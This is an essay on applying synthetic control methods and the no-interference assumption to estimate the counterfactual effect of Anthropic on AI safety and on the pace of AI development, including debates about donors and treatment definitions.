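# Synthetic controls and the no-interference assumption for frontier AI labs

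## What a synthetic control is and why one is wanted for an AI lab

A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison units, such as countries or firms, that estimates what would have happened to another unit if some event had not occurred. Economists have used the method since 2003, mostly to study events that affected one large unit and could not be repeated as experiments, such as decades of terrorism in the Basque Country, a tobacco law in California, and the reunification of Germany. Companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, are hard to study for the same reason. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, holds that its presence at the frontier makes AI safer, while critics hold that another well-funded competitor speeds up a dangerous race. Both claims depend on what would have happened if Anthropic had been absent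 or had acted differently. These are two separate scenarios, and neither can be observed.

### Anthropic's justification

Dubach's blog essay *Two Anthropics* splits Anthropic's 2021 founding argument into two parts. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded developers work at the frontier, so some of them should work there. The second is that a frontier lab that competes on safety will lead its rivals to improve their safety too, in a "race to the top". A safety-motivated lab is one that, like Anthropic, justifies building frontier models by the effect it expects to have on AI safety.

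Anthropic has since applied the first half to slowing down. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay about AI systems that help build their successors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that an effective slowdown would likely be good. But they argue that everyone could end up less safe if it merely let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". One lab could pause alone immediately, but they think this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would change who the front-runner is. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

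The company took a similar line with investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a prospectus for a public sale of shares. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the company claims in the prospectus a "different approach from that of a typical company". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own. On this reading, it will admit outside evaluators, but anything beyond that has to happen across the industry. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it cannot assure investors that "the expected positive impact" of its work will come about, a disclaimer highlighted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

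Anthropic's impact, in this sense, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the company. Critics often accept the list of safety research and published policies that Anthropic's defenders cite, but reply that other people would have done much of it anyway, or that Anthropic's releases pushed OpenAI and Google to release sooner. Adding up the good and bad things Anthropic has done can't settle this, because it also requires an estimate of what would have happened without Anthropic.

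### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a notation for the missing history. They call the event under study the treatment and the unit that underwent it the treated unit. Every unit then has two potential outcomes at every date, one with the treatment and one without. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to data from outside experiments. If the treated unit is number 1, the effect of the treatment at date *t* is

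$$\tau_{1t} = Y^{I}_{1t} - Y^{N}_{1t}$$

where *I* stands for the intervention and *N* for no intervention. After the treatment, the first term is simply what happened. The second is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the treatment, and no amount of further data on the treated unit will reveal it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of how much safety testing a lab publishes stands at 70 for Anthropic in some year. The same observed 70 means an effect of +10 if the index would have stood at 60 without the treatment, or −5 if it would have stood at 75.

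A drug trial assigns patients to the drug at random, so the untreated patients show how the treated ones would have done, on average, without it. There is only one Anthropic, and it was not randomly assigned to a treatment. Comparing the company with its own past fails because too much else changed over the same years. Comparing it with a single rival is better, but someone has to choose the rival. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), a guide by one of the method's inventors, raises this problem with older case studies in economics, such as David Card's comparison of Miami with four other cities after Cuban migrants arrived in 1980. Researchers often defended their choice of comparison in such studies with little more than an informal claim of similarity, and with so few large units to choose from, there may be no single good match.

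### The estimator and its weights

The synthetic control method replaces the single rival with a blend, and replaces the informal choice with a calculation. The units that may enter the blend are the donors, and together they form the donor pool. If there are *J* of them, numbered 2 to *J* + 1, each gets a weight *w*, and the estimate of the counterfactual is the sum of each donor's outcome times its weight:

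$$\hat{Y}^{N}_{1t} = \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}$$

The estimated effect is the observed outcome minus that sum. No weight may fall below zero, and the weights must add up to one.

To find the weights, the researcher collects predictors of the outcome for every unit, all from the pre-period, the dates before the treatment. These usually include earlier values of the outcome itself. A computer then searches for the blend whose predictors lie closest to those of the treated unit, by making this sum of squared gaps as small as possible:

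$$\sum_{h=1}^{k} v_h \left( X_{h1} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j X_{hj} \right)^2$$

Here $X_{hj}$ is the value of predictor *h* for unit *j*, and the constants $v_h$ set how much each predictor counts. The researcher can choose the constants by hand or from the data. One way to use the data is to split the pre-period in two, fit the weights on the first half under different constants, and keep the constants whose weights best predict the second half.

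The researcher chooses the weights using only data from before the treatment, then applies those same weights to the donors' later outcomes. Abadie points out that a researcher could publish the weights before the later outcomes exist, which would rule out trying different weights until one set gives the desired result. That safeguard seems quite valuable for a subject as partisan as the merits of Anthropic.

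Ordinary regression also produces a weighted combination of donors, but it allows negative weights, so it can match a treated unit that resembles none of the donors. The restriction on a synthetic control's weights prevents this. If the treated unit is too unusual, the mismatch stays visible in the pre-period, and Abadie advises against using the method.

The first application dates from 2003, when Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal combined data from other Spanish regions to approximate a Basque Country without terrorism. A Wall Street Journal article, reproduced in the lecture slides *Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), reports that they concluded the violence had held back growth per person by as much as 10 percent. Several research groups later built a "doppelganger" United Kingdom from similar economies and estimated that by the start of 2018 the British economy was around 2 percent smaller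 than it would have been if the country had voted to remain in the EU.

### West Germany after reunification

Abadie's most detailed example comes from a 2015 study he published with Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller. The treatment is German reunification in 1990, the treated unit is the former West Germany, and the outcome is GDP per head. The donor pool consists of 16 other industrialized countries.

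Five of the 16 donor countries received weight: Austria 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11 and the Netherlands 0.09. The other eleven, including France and the United Kingdom, got zero. The next table compares West Germany before reunification with this blend, with Austria (the single country most like West Germany), and with the simple average of all 16 donors.

| Predictor | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Austria alone | Average of 16 donors |
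|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head (US dollars) | 15,808.9 | 15,802.2 | 14,817.0 | 13,669.4 |
| Inflation rate | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 59.8 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Industry share | 34.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.8 |
| Investment rate | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.9 |

The GDP figures are averages for 1981 to 1990. The blend's figure differs from West Germany's by less than 7 dollars, or 0.04 percent. The plain average is off by about 2,140 dollars, or 13.5 percent, and Austria alone by about 990 dollars. The blend fits worst on inflation, because West Germany's was unusually low and no weighting of these countries that also fits the other predictors produces a rate that low.

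The blend tracks West German GDP per head closely from 1960 to 1990, even though the only GDP figure the researchers used to construct it was the average for the 1980s. This fit is perhaps more persuasive than the table. After 1990, West Germany falls below its synthetic counterpart, and the gap is the estimated cost of reunification to West Germans.

The weights also show how much each country contributes to that estimate. For every dollar that Austrian GDP per head gained after 1990, the estimate for a West Germany without reunification rises by 42 cents. Anyone who knows something about Austria in the 1990s can therefore challenge the estimate. This is much harder with a regression that spreads small positive and negative weights over all 16 countries.

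### Why a match in the past might last

A blend that matched West Germany before 1990 need not have gone on matching it. The reason to expect so is a picture of how outcomes move, which economists call a factor model. In this picture common shocks, such as an oil crisis or a world recession, reach every unit, but in different strengths. An export economy feels a slump in world trade more than a closed one does. Written out, the outcome without treatment is

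$$Y^{N}_{jt} = \delta_t + \theta_t Z_j + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

The first term affects all units equally. $Z_j$ holds unit *j*'s observed traits and $\mu_j$ its unobserved ones, while $\theta_t$ and $\lambda_t$ are the common shocks whose effects depend on those traits. The last term is noise specific to one unit at one date. The weights are meant to give the blend the same $Z$ and $\mu$ as the treated unit. If both match, every common shock moves the blend and the treated unit alike, including shocks that come after the treatment.

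In an invented example, a chip shortage delays developer A's next model by two months and developer B's by eight, and it would have delayed the treated lab's by five. A blend of half A and half B copies that five-month delay exactly. A new regulation then delays A by four months and B not at all, and it would have delayed the treated lab by four. The same blend gives a delay of only two months. Matching the regulation's effect takes a blend made entirely of A, which gives two months for the chip shortage instead of five. With two donors and two kinds of shock, there may be no weights that work for both, and the only remedy is to add more varied donors.

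Researchers can't observe the strengths in $\mu$ directly, so they infer them from the fit in the pre-period, which has $T_0$ dates. A blend with the wrong strengths can match the treated unit on a few dates if the noise happens to make up the difference, but this is unlikely to happen over many dates. Abadie's slides give a formal limit on the resulting bias. The slowest-shrinking part of this limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T_0}$, so four times as many dates cut it in half. The limit rises with the number of donors, because a larger pool makes an accidental match more likely, and it holds only if the pre-period fit is close.

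The model also requires each unit's strengths to stay the same over time. That is a tolerable approximation for Austria between 1960 and 2003. It is harder to believe of a company founded in 2021 whose first-half revenue rose from $1.2 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reports from the prospectus. Such growth also limits which outcomes make sense. Because the weights add up to one, the outcome must not grow with the unit's size. GDP per head meets this condition, as does the share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety research.

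### Applications to AI so far

No one appears to have published a synthetic control of a frontier AI lab. The closest study is *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), which estimated how the sudden prominence of deep learning changed organizations' participation in AI conferences. It treats AI conferences as the treated units and builds the counterfactual from other computer science conferences, using a generalized version of the method that can handle several treated units at once. On a smaller scale, freeCodeCamp's programming tutorial *Product Experimentation with Synthetic Control* applies the method to customers' workspaces. One workspace switches to a new language model in week 20, and a weighted average of workspaces still on the old model is used to estimate what would have happened without the switch.

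Two recent papers use other methods to address questions closer to the dispute about Anthropic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much faster competing labs develop than they would under a common rule. It models the counterfactual as a mathematical game in which each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. The paper sets one parameter, the sensitivity of the contest, so that racing labs spend 50 percent, and the answer presumably depends a good deal on that choice. Its counterfactual also includes all the labs, only better coordinated, so it doesn't show what would happen if one lab were missing.

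The other paper, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), studies Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws in software. Those firms went on to find and disclose many more flaws. The paper also studies independent researchers who used to look for flaws in the same firms' code. These researchers did not receive the model, but they were not an untreated comparison group because they now had to compete with it. Some faced much more competition than others, depending on whose code they worked on, and the paper measures that exposure.

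### The no-interference assumption

Those researchers illustrate a condition that the estimator needs and that its formula hides. The sum of weighted donors uses the outcomes that the donors actually had. It treats them as the outcomes that the donors would have had if the treatment had never happened to anyone. The two are equal only if treating one unit leaves the outcomes of all other units unchanged, and this is the no-interference assumption. If $Y_{jt}(1)$ is the outcome of donor *j* when unit 1 undergoes the treatment and $Y_{jt}(0)$ its outcome when unit 1 does not, the assumption is that

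$$Y_{jt}(1) = Y_{jt}(0) \quad \text{for every donor } j \text{ and every date } t$$

The no-interference assumption is that treating one unit does not affect the outcomes of others. Any such effect is a spillover. Abadie traces the assumption to Rubin (1980), who included it in what he named the stable unit treatment value assumption. The statistician David Cox had stated much the same requirement for experiments in 1958. The assumption fails in ordinary settings, for example when vaccinating one child lowers the chance that the child next door falls ill.

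Abadie calls the absence of spillovers a strong restriction, and it may not hold in his own example. Austria borders West Germany and makes up 42 percent of its synthetic control. Reunification may have drawn demand and investment away from Austria and towards the east of Germany, in which case the synthetic control includes some of the effect it is supposed to exclude. A researcher who worries about this can drop Austria and refit with the other fifteen countries, but this removes a good donor, because neighbours tend to feel the same regional shocks as the treated unit. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than industrialized countries, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and chips.

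The no-interference assumption is a bigger problem for a safety-motivated lab, because it contradicts the claim being tested. The second half of Anthropic's founding argument is that rivals behave more safely because Anthropic competes with them on safety, which is a spillover. The critics' charge that Anthropic speeds up the race also depends on a spillover, since one more competitor can speed up a race only if the others respond. A researcher who builds Anthropic's counterfactual from OpenAI and Google therefore assumes that both claims are false.

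The no-interference assumption may still be closer to the truth for some outcomes than for others. Anthropic's remark that a lone pause would change the front-runner suggests the company thinks its rivals' pace does not depend much on its own actions. If so, interference might be slight for the speed of development and large for safety practice. Critics would dispute the claim about speed, and the claim about safety practice is also uncertain. Rival labs have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but Dubach notes that regulatory pressure on all the labs could explain the resemblance without any influence from Anthropic. Such pressure would be a common shock, which a synthetic control can handle if it affected the weighted combination of donors about as strongly as it affected Anthropic.

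## Stating the treatment and the world without it

Before estimating Anthropic's effect, a researcher has to name its supposed cause. People who argue about the company shift between at least four candidates: its founding in 2021, its move to releasing frontier models in early 2024, its safety policies, and the safety motive behind all of these. Removing each one leaves a different world to compare against. The founding is the hardest to handle and the policies are the easiest, so it makes sense to start with the policies.

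### A single policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and to holding models back if the safeguards were not ready. In the world without this policy, Anthropic would have had the same staff and investors but no such document. It would still have tested and released models, so its untreated outcome is well defined.

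The researcher still has to say how long Anthropic would have gone without a policy. If it hadn't written one in September, it might never have written one, or it might have written one within weeks, because the British government asked leading developers to set out such policies before its AI Safety Summit that November. In the first case the policy could have effects for years, and in the second Anthropic only had a policy a few weeks earlier than it otherwise would have. Having a scaling policy can't be the outcome, because it is the treatment. A better outcome is something the policy was meant to change, such as the share of dangerous-capability tests that a lab finishes before it releases a model.

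Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy, which made a pause depend partly on its competitors, can also be defined as a treatment. The untreated company is then one that kept its earlier commitments. But Anthropic had already amended those commitments, including in October 2024 and May 2025, so the researcher has to decide whether the old text would have stayed the same without the rewrite or kept changing in small steps.

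### The move to frontier releases

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than the best models then available. If the treatment is this decision to compete at the frontier, the untreated Anthropic is one that kept releasing models only after another developer had released equally capable ones.

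That company is fairly easy to imagine, because Anthropic had behaved much like it for two years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a November 2025 post explaining his move, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says there is some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. He also thinks Anthropic took costly steps to avoid doing so.

The treatment date is uncertain. In 2023 Claude could already read much longer documents than ChatGPT, and in April of that year the press reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. OpenAI and Google could have started reacting then, almost a year before Claude 3. If they did, some of the data the researcher counts as untreated already contains part of the effect. The usual remedy is to move the treatment date back to the earliest date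 anyone could have reacted, which shortens the pre-period.

The untreated outcome also becomes harder to define over time. A lab that stays second-best earns less, raises less money and buys fewer chips. By 2026 it might have fallen so far behind that it no longer counted as a frontier developer, and comparing its conduct with OpenAI's would make little sense. The estimate is probably meaningful for a year or two after March 2024, and doubtful after that.

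### The safety motive

Much of the praise for Anthropic, and much of the suspicion, concerns its motive more than any single decision. Fortune (2023) reported that Anthropic originally billed itself as a "safer" AI company, so it professed this motive from the beginning. That leaves no pre-treatment period from which to estimate the synthetic control's weights.

It is also unclear what Anthropic would be without the motive. It would have hired different people and taken money from different investors, and its founders might have had no reason to leave OpenAI. Statisticians describe this difficulty with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that the effect of a trait is only as clear as the account of what would change it. A researcher could replace the motive with an event, such as a new chief executive with no interest in safety taking over on a known date. The untreated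 outcome would then be clear, but no such event has happened at Anthropic.

The rivals make this worse because they share the motive to some degree. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind, now part of Google, also talked about the dangers of advanced AI. A comparison with them would estimate the effect of having more of the motive, or of acting on it more, and nobody has a way to measure either.

### The founding

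Anthropic's founding can be dated to 2021, but it has no untreated outcome. If the researchers who left OpenAI had not started the company, there would be no Anthropic in 2024 whose conduct anyone could measure, so the term $Y^{N}_{1t}$ refers to nothing. West Germany, by contrast, would still have existed without reunification and would have had a GDP, although nobody observed it.

For some outcomes, zero might serve as the value in a world without Anthropic. A company that doesn't exist spends nothing on safety research, so all of Anthropic's safety spending would count as the effect of its founding on its own spending. But a synthetic control needs an outcome that doesn't depend on size, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety. Outcomes of this kind are undefined for a lab that never existed, because a share of no computing power is zero divided by zero.

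There are two ways around this, and both change the question. One is to treat the unit as a position in the market, such as third frontier developer, rather than as a company. Anthropic holds that position in the actual world, and an ordinary firm holds it in the world without Anthropic. That firm does have conduct, and a blend of existing ordinary firms is a reasonable guess at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blend uses 4 percent of its computing power for safety and Anthropic uses 10 percent. The effect of having Anthropic in that position is then 6 percentage points.

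This replacement-firm reading is probably closest to what people mean when they say that Anthropic is better than whoever would have been there instead. It assumes that another firm would have been there, and it still depends on the no-interference assumption.

The alternative is to treat the whole AI industry as the unit. The industry would exist without Anthropic, so its outcomes have untreated values, such as the date on which some developer first reaches a given capability. Reactions by rivals and the arrival of replacement firms are no longer a problem, because they happen inside the unit and are part of the effect. But this leaves one treated unit and no donors (*J* = 0), so there are no outcomes to average into a synthetic control.

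People who take the whole-industry view have to rely on informed imagination. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, removes the safety motive from everyone. It imagines that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or Sam Altman of OpenAI, and that prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton never became worried. In this history, language models arrive in 2025 and take over office work without years of hype, and nobody discusses catastrophic risks. The essay acknowledges the danger of reasoning from fictional evidence. Such a story can show which assumptions matter, but it provides no data for testing them.

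Both readings also need an account of where Anthropic's staff would have worked otherwise. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that anyone imagining the world without the company should ask what all of its current staff would be doing instead. Some of the founders might have stayed at OpenAI, which would then have had more safety researchers and more people who knew how to build large models. The founding therefore changed OpenAI by removing staff, even before the two companies competed, which makes it harder to use OpenAI as an untreated comparison.

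### The effects as a list

The effects on the rivals need a notation of their own, and Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, provide one. They give every unit its own effect, whether or not it underwent the treatment:

$$\alpha_j = Y_{jt}(1) - Y_{jt}(0), \qquad \alpha = (\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \ldots, \alpha_N)$$

The brackets mean the same as in the no-interference assumption, and *N* is the number of units, including the treated one. All the effects are for a single date after the treatment. The first entry is the direct effect on the treated unit, here Anthropic, and each other entry is the spillover on one rival. A standard synthetic control estimates the first entry and assumes the others are zero.

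The next table fills in such lists with invented numbers. The treatment is Anthropic's move to frontier releases, for which every entry has a meaning.

| Outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety tests finished before release (percentage points), if there is a race to the top | +10 | +6 | +4 |
| Months between major releases, if Anthropic speeds up the race | −4 | −3 | −2 |
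| Either outcome, under the no-interference assumption | any value | 0 | 0 |

"Race to the top" is a claim about the second and third numbers in the first row. If those were zero, Anthropic might still be a careful company, but no one would be following its example. "It shortened timelines", meaning that it brought forward the arrival of very powerful AI, is mostly a claim about the same two columns in the second row, although Anthropic's own faster releases count too. Both claims could be true because they concern different outcomes. Anyone who believes both would have to decide whether more testing is worth having less time before very powerful AI arrives.

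In most applications of the method, spillovers are a nuisance. Cao and Dowd use the example of a cigarette tax in California, which may send some smokers to shops in Nevada. An official who wants to know how the tax changed sales in California would prefer that it had no effect on Nevada. The dispute about Anthropic, however, is mainly about its effect on rivals, since hardly anyone doubts that Anthropic itself behaves differently from an ordinary firm in some respects.

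For the founding, Anthropic's entry is undefined because Anthropic has no conduct in a world where it was never founded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind existed before 2021, so their entries are defined. OpenAI's is its conduct in a world with Anthropic minus its conduct in a world without it. A standard synthetic control of the founding would therefore try to estimate the undefined entry and assume that the others are zero.

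The notation also shows that, as Cao and Dowd note, the researcher sees only two situations, one in which no unit has been treated and one in which only unit 1 has. Without further assumptions, the data provide no information about what would have happened if unit 2 had been treated first, or if all units had been treated. So even perfect data on the labs after September 2023 could not show whether a scaling policy from OpenAI would have drawn more imitators than Anthropic's did.

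OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own safety policies. If they did so because of Anthropic, their policies are part of its effect and belong in the list. If they would have done so anyway, there are several treated units and the simple list no longer applies. The researcher has to choose between these interpretations before estimating anything, even though the choice depends on the influence that the estimate is supposed to measure.

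### The case that the founders accelerated AI

This case has two parts that need different estimates. The older part concerns the founders' years at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and several other future founders wrote a paper on scaling laws, published in January 2020, which described how performance improves with more data, more computing power and larger models. Critics argue that no other company was then prepared to train language models on such a scale. They point to Google, whose executives moved decisively only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Carlsmith accepts part of this. He thinks Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities in the past, and cites Amodei's work on the early GPT models.

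All of this happened before Anthropic existed. The treatment is a decision, made around 2019, to scale up the GPT models, and the treated unit is OpenAI. Even a good estimate of the effect of founding Anthropic would exclude the effect of that decision. If a synthetic control were fitted to data from before 2021, its baseline would also include the pace that Anthropic's founders had set at OpenAI. It may be fair to criticize the founders for their part in the scaling, but that is irrelevant to whether the company has done harm.

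The newer part of the case, that a third well-funded competitor made the others hurry, does need the rivals' entries for pace, with either the founding or the move to frontier releases as the treatment. A commenter in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the charge to newcomers, saying that Elon Musk's xAI and the start-up Inflection arguably started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Another replies that they would probably have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. If the first commenter is right, the earlier problem with the list of effects recurs, because xAI, too, would not exist in the world without Anthropic and so would have no conduct to list there.

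Some defenders accept that there was a speed-up but dispute that it did harm. Chips get better and cheaper each year, so developers who started later could have scaled up faster, and powerful models would have arrived more suddenly. On this view, the effect on pace was large in the early 2020s and would shrink as the slower world caught up. A single number for "how much Anthropic shortened timelines" would hide that pattern, so the estimate has to give the effect at each date.

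### The reply that OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone would be less safe

Anthropic's defenders often say that critics should compare the company with a frontier that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to themselves, rather than with nothing. They doubt that in that world the UK's AI Security Institute would work as closely with developers, or that researchers would have done as much work on model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. They also expect that safety research would have less money, since much of its expected funding comes from people who own shares in Anthropic.

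Carlsmith makes a more cautious version of the argument. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain good things, such as sharing alignment research on frontier models and showing the public alarming model behaviour. He also thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He weighs this against the company's contribution to the AI race and concludes that Anthropic is net positive in expectation. He writes that he feels "worse in the no-Anthropic case" when he imagines the current landscape with and without the company.

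He was about to join the company when he wrote this, but he admits he is less sure than he would like to be. He also warns that the thought experiment may mislead, because Anthropic has attracted so much of the field's talent, and those people would have been doing something else without the company.

The reply needs two different estimates. Anthropic's own research calls for the whole-industry reading, since the question is whether anyone else would have done it. Claims about how OpenAI would have treated outside testers call for the entry for Anthropic's effect on OpenAI's safety practice. Defenders tend to assume that this entry is positive, but one argument implies that it is negative and that Anthropic's presence makes both OpenAI and Google behave worse. If three labs are equally likely to win the race, each has a one in three chance. Removing one raises the chance for each of the others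 to one in two, which gives them 50% more to gain from making their own systems safe. Two companies can also reach an agreement more easily than three.

This argument seems sound, but it assumes that only two labs remain and that nobody takes Anthropic's place. With xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers also in the race, the loss of one competitor changes each lab's chances much less.

### The dispute over a replacement

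Commenters in the forum discussion that followed Amazon's announcement in September 2023 mainly disagreed about whether anyone would have taken Anthropic's place. One thought that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into an "alignment-agnostic" company, with no particular interest in keeping AI systems under control. On this view, Anthropic taxes the money flowing into AI and spends the proceeds on alignment. The commenter put the tax at 50 percent, as a rough order of magnitude, but gave no evidence for it.

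Another commenter replied that in the most likely world without Anthropic, no such company could have competed with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had nowhere to invest the money. Anthropic's founders had been largely responsible for OpenAI's success in scaling up GPT, and people like that were scarce. A third commenter asked why a new company couldn't have hired such people away from the leading labs.

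The two positions imply different effects for the same investment, even if we take the full 4 billion dollars and the 50 percent tax at face value. If Amazon would otherwise have funded an indifferent company, Anthropic moved 2 billion dollars from capabilities to safety. If Amazon would have kept its money out of frontier AI, Anthropic added 2 billion dollars to each. The estimated effect on capabilities spending changes from a decrease to an increase, although both sides agree about what Anthropic did.

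A similar calculation works for the rivals. Let *p* be the probability that an ordinary firm would have filled the gap. The expected effect on a rival is then

$$\alpha_j = Y_j(\text{Anthropic}) - \left[\, p\,Y_j(\text{replacement}) + (1-p)\,Y_j(\text{gap}) \,\right]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI releases a major model every 8 months when it faces either Anthropic or an ordinary replacement, and every 11 months when it faces neither. If *p*, the probability that a replacement would exist without Anthropic, is 0.5, the expected interval without Anthropic is 9.5 months, so Anthropic shortens the interval by 1.5 months. If *p* is 0.9, Anthropic shortens it by only 0.3 months. Two people who agree about how OpenAI responds to competition can therefore differ by a factor of five in their estimates of Anthropic's effect because they assume different values of *p*.

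Later events offer some evidence about *p*. xAI, founded in 2023, built models that came within months of the leaders, which suggests that a new lab could overcome the shortage of talent. But it did so after ChatGPT had shown investors what language models were worth, and when Anthropic was already competing. xAI's progress is therefore stronger evidence that someone could have filled the gap than that someone would have filled it by 2022.

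People in the discussion disagreed partly because they had not said which treatment they meant. The commenter who thought xAI and Inflection would have started anyway added that they had been imagining a world in which Anthropic turned Amazon down, while others had imagined a world without Anthropic. Turning Amazon down is a much easier treatment to study, because it has a date and Anthropic exists either way. It also settles the argument about the newcomers, because both companies were already in business by September 2023, so Amazon's investment cannot have caused them to start.

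## Which AI developers could serve as donors

After choosing a treatment, a researcher has to decide which rivals may enter the weighted average. Abadie advises leaving out units that adopted a similar treatment during the study, units that suffered large shocks of their own, and units whose characteristics differ a lot from the treated unit's. The obvious candidates are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A researcher could add smaller developers, such as Cohere in Canada. Economists usually apply these rules to dozens of states or countries, and applying them to these eight companies leaves very few donors.

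### The reasons for the rules

If a donor adopts a similar treatment, its outcome includes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure, so subtracting that outcome hides part of the effect. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller faced this problem in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, when they estimated how much a 1988 tobacco law reduced smoking in California. They excluded four states that had started large anti-tobacco programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia, which left 38 states. Their data stop in 2000 because many other states adopted anti-tobacco measures around then.

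Some of the 38 donor states had raised cigarette taxes by smaller amounts. The researchers kept them because a partly treated donor should, if anything, make California's law look less effective than it was. Understating the effect is a more acceptable error than exaggerating it.

A donor's own shocks distort the estimate too. Abadie makes an exception for shocks that the treated unit would also have suffered, since its counterfactual should include those. In their study of West Germany, *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011) excluded Finland and Sweden, which had financial crises in the early 1990s, and Ireland, which had a boom. Dropping them made little difference, because all three got zero weight when the researchers put them back. They also excluded Luxembourg and Iceland because their economies were small and peculiar, and Turkey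 because it was much poorer than the other countries.

### Interpolation bias

Dissimilar units are worth excluding beforehand because the search for weights can produce a close match by averaging two donors that are each very different from the treated unit. In the California study's example, an equal blend of a state that is 65 percent white and one that is 95 percent white exactly matches a state that is 80 percent white. The blend will predict the matched state's smoking well only if smoking varies roughly linearly with racial composition.

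If *x* is a trait and *f(x)* the outcome it leads to, the blend works when

$$\sum_{j} w_j f(x_j) = f\left(\sum_{j} w_j x_j\right)$$

and this is true for all weights only if *f* is a straight line. The error that arises when it isn't is called interpolation bias.

A law with a revenue threshold can make a blend of donors a poor comparison for a lab, even if the blend matches the lab's revenue. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, places some duties only on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Suppose a lab earns 600 million dollars a year, donor A earns 100 million and donor B earns 1,100 million, so that an equal blend of A and B also earns 600 million. If the law made every developer above the threshold complete 20 percentage points more of its safety tests before release, the lab's and B's completion rates would each rise by 20 points, A's wouldn't change,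 and the blend's would rise by 10. A researcher studying one of the lab's own policies would attribute the 10-point gap to that policy, though the law caused it. The researcher couldn't detect this problem from the pre-period fit, because all three companies could have moved together until the law took effect.

One remedy is to drop donors that are individually far from the treated unit. Another is to choose the weights with a penalty that grows with each donor's distance. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2022), in *Synthetic Controls in Action*, also prefer a small pool of similar donors to a large one. In their simulations, only one of 19 donors responded to the same common shocks as the treated unit. When the data contained little noise, the method gave that donor almost all the weight. When the noise was eight times as large, that donor got less than half, and the rest went to donors that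 matched the treated unit by chance. Adding a dozen AI start-ups to the pool would therefore be a mistake, even though there are only eight candidates.

### When the rivals adopted safety frameworks

The similar-treatment rule matters most for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, because most of the company's rivals later published similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before a summit on AI safety in Seoul.

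On 21 May 2024, the first day of that summit, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Cohere, had agreed to a set of safety commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a report by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models.

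Meta and Cohere published their frameworks in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. xAI released a draft the same month and a finished version in August. The updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with frameworks by December 2025. Mistral was not one of them, and METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still included it among the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework.

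The Chinese developers are harder to classify. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not make the Seoul promises, since Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But both signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024. Whether that pledge counts as a similar treatment depends on what the signatories meant by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls it an example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western concerns. If that reading is right, the pledge is a different treatment and both companies pass this rule.

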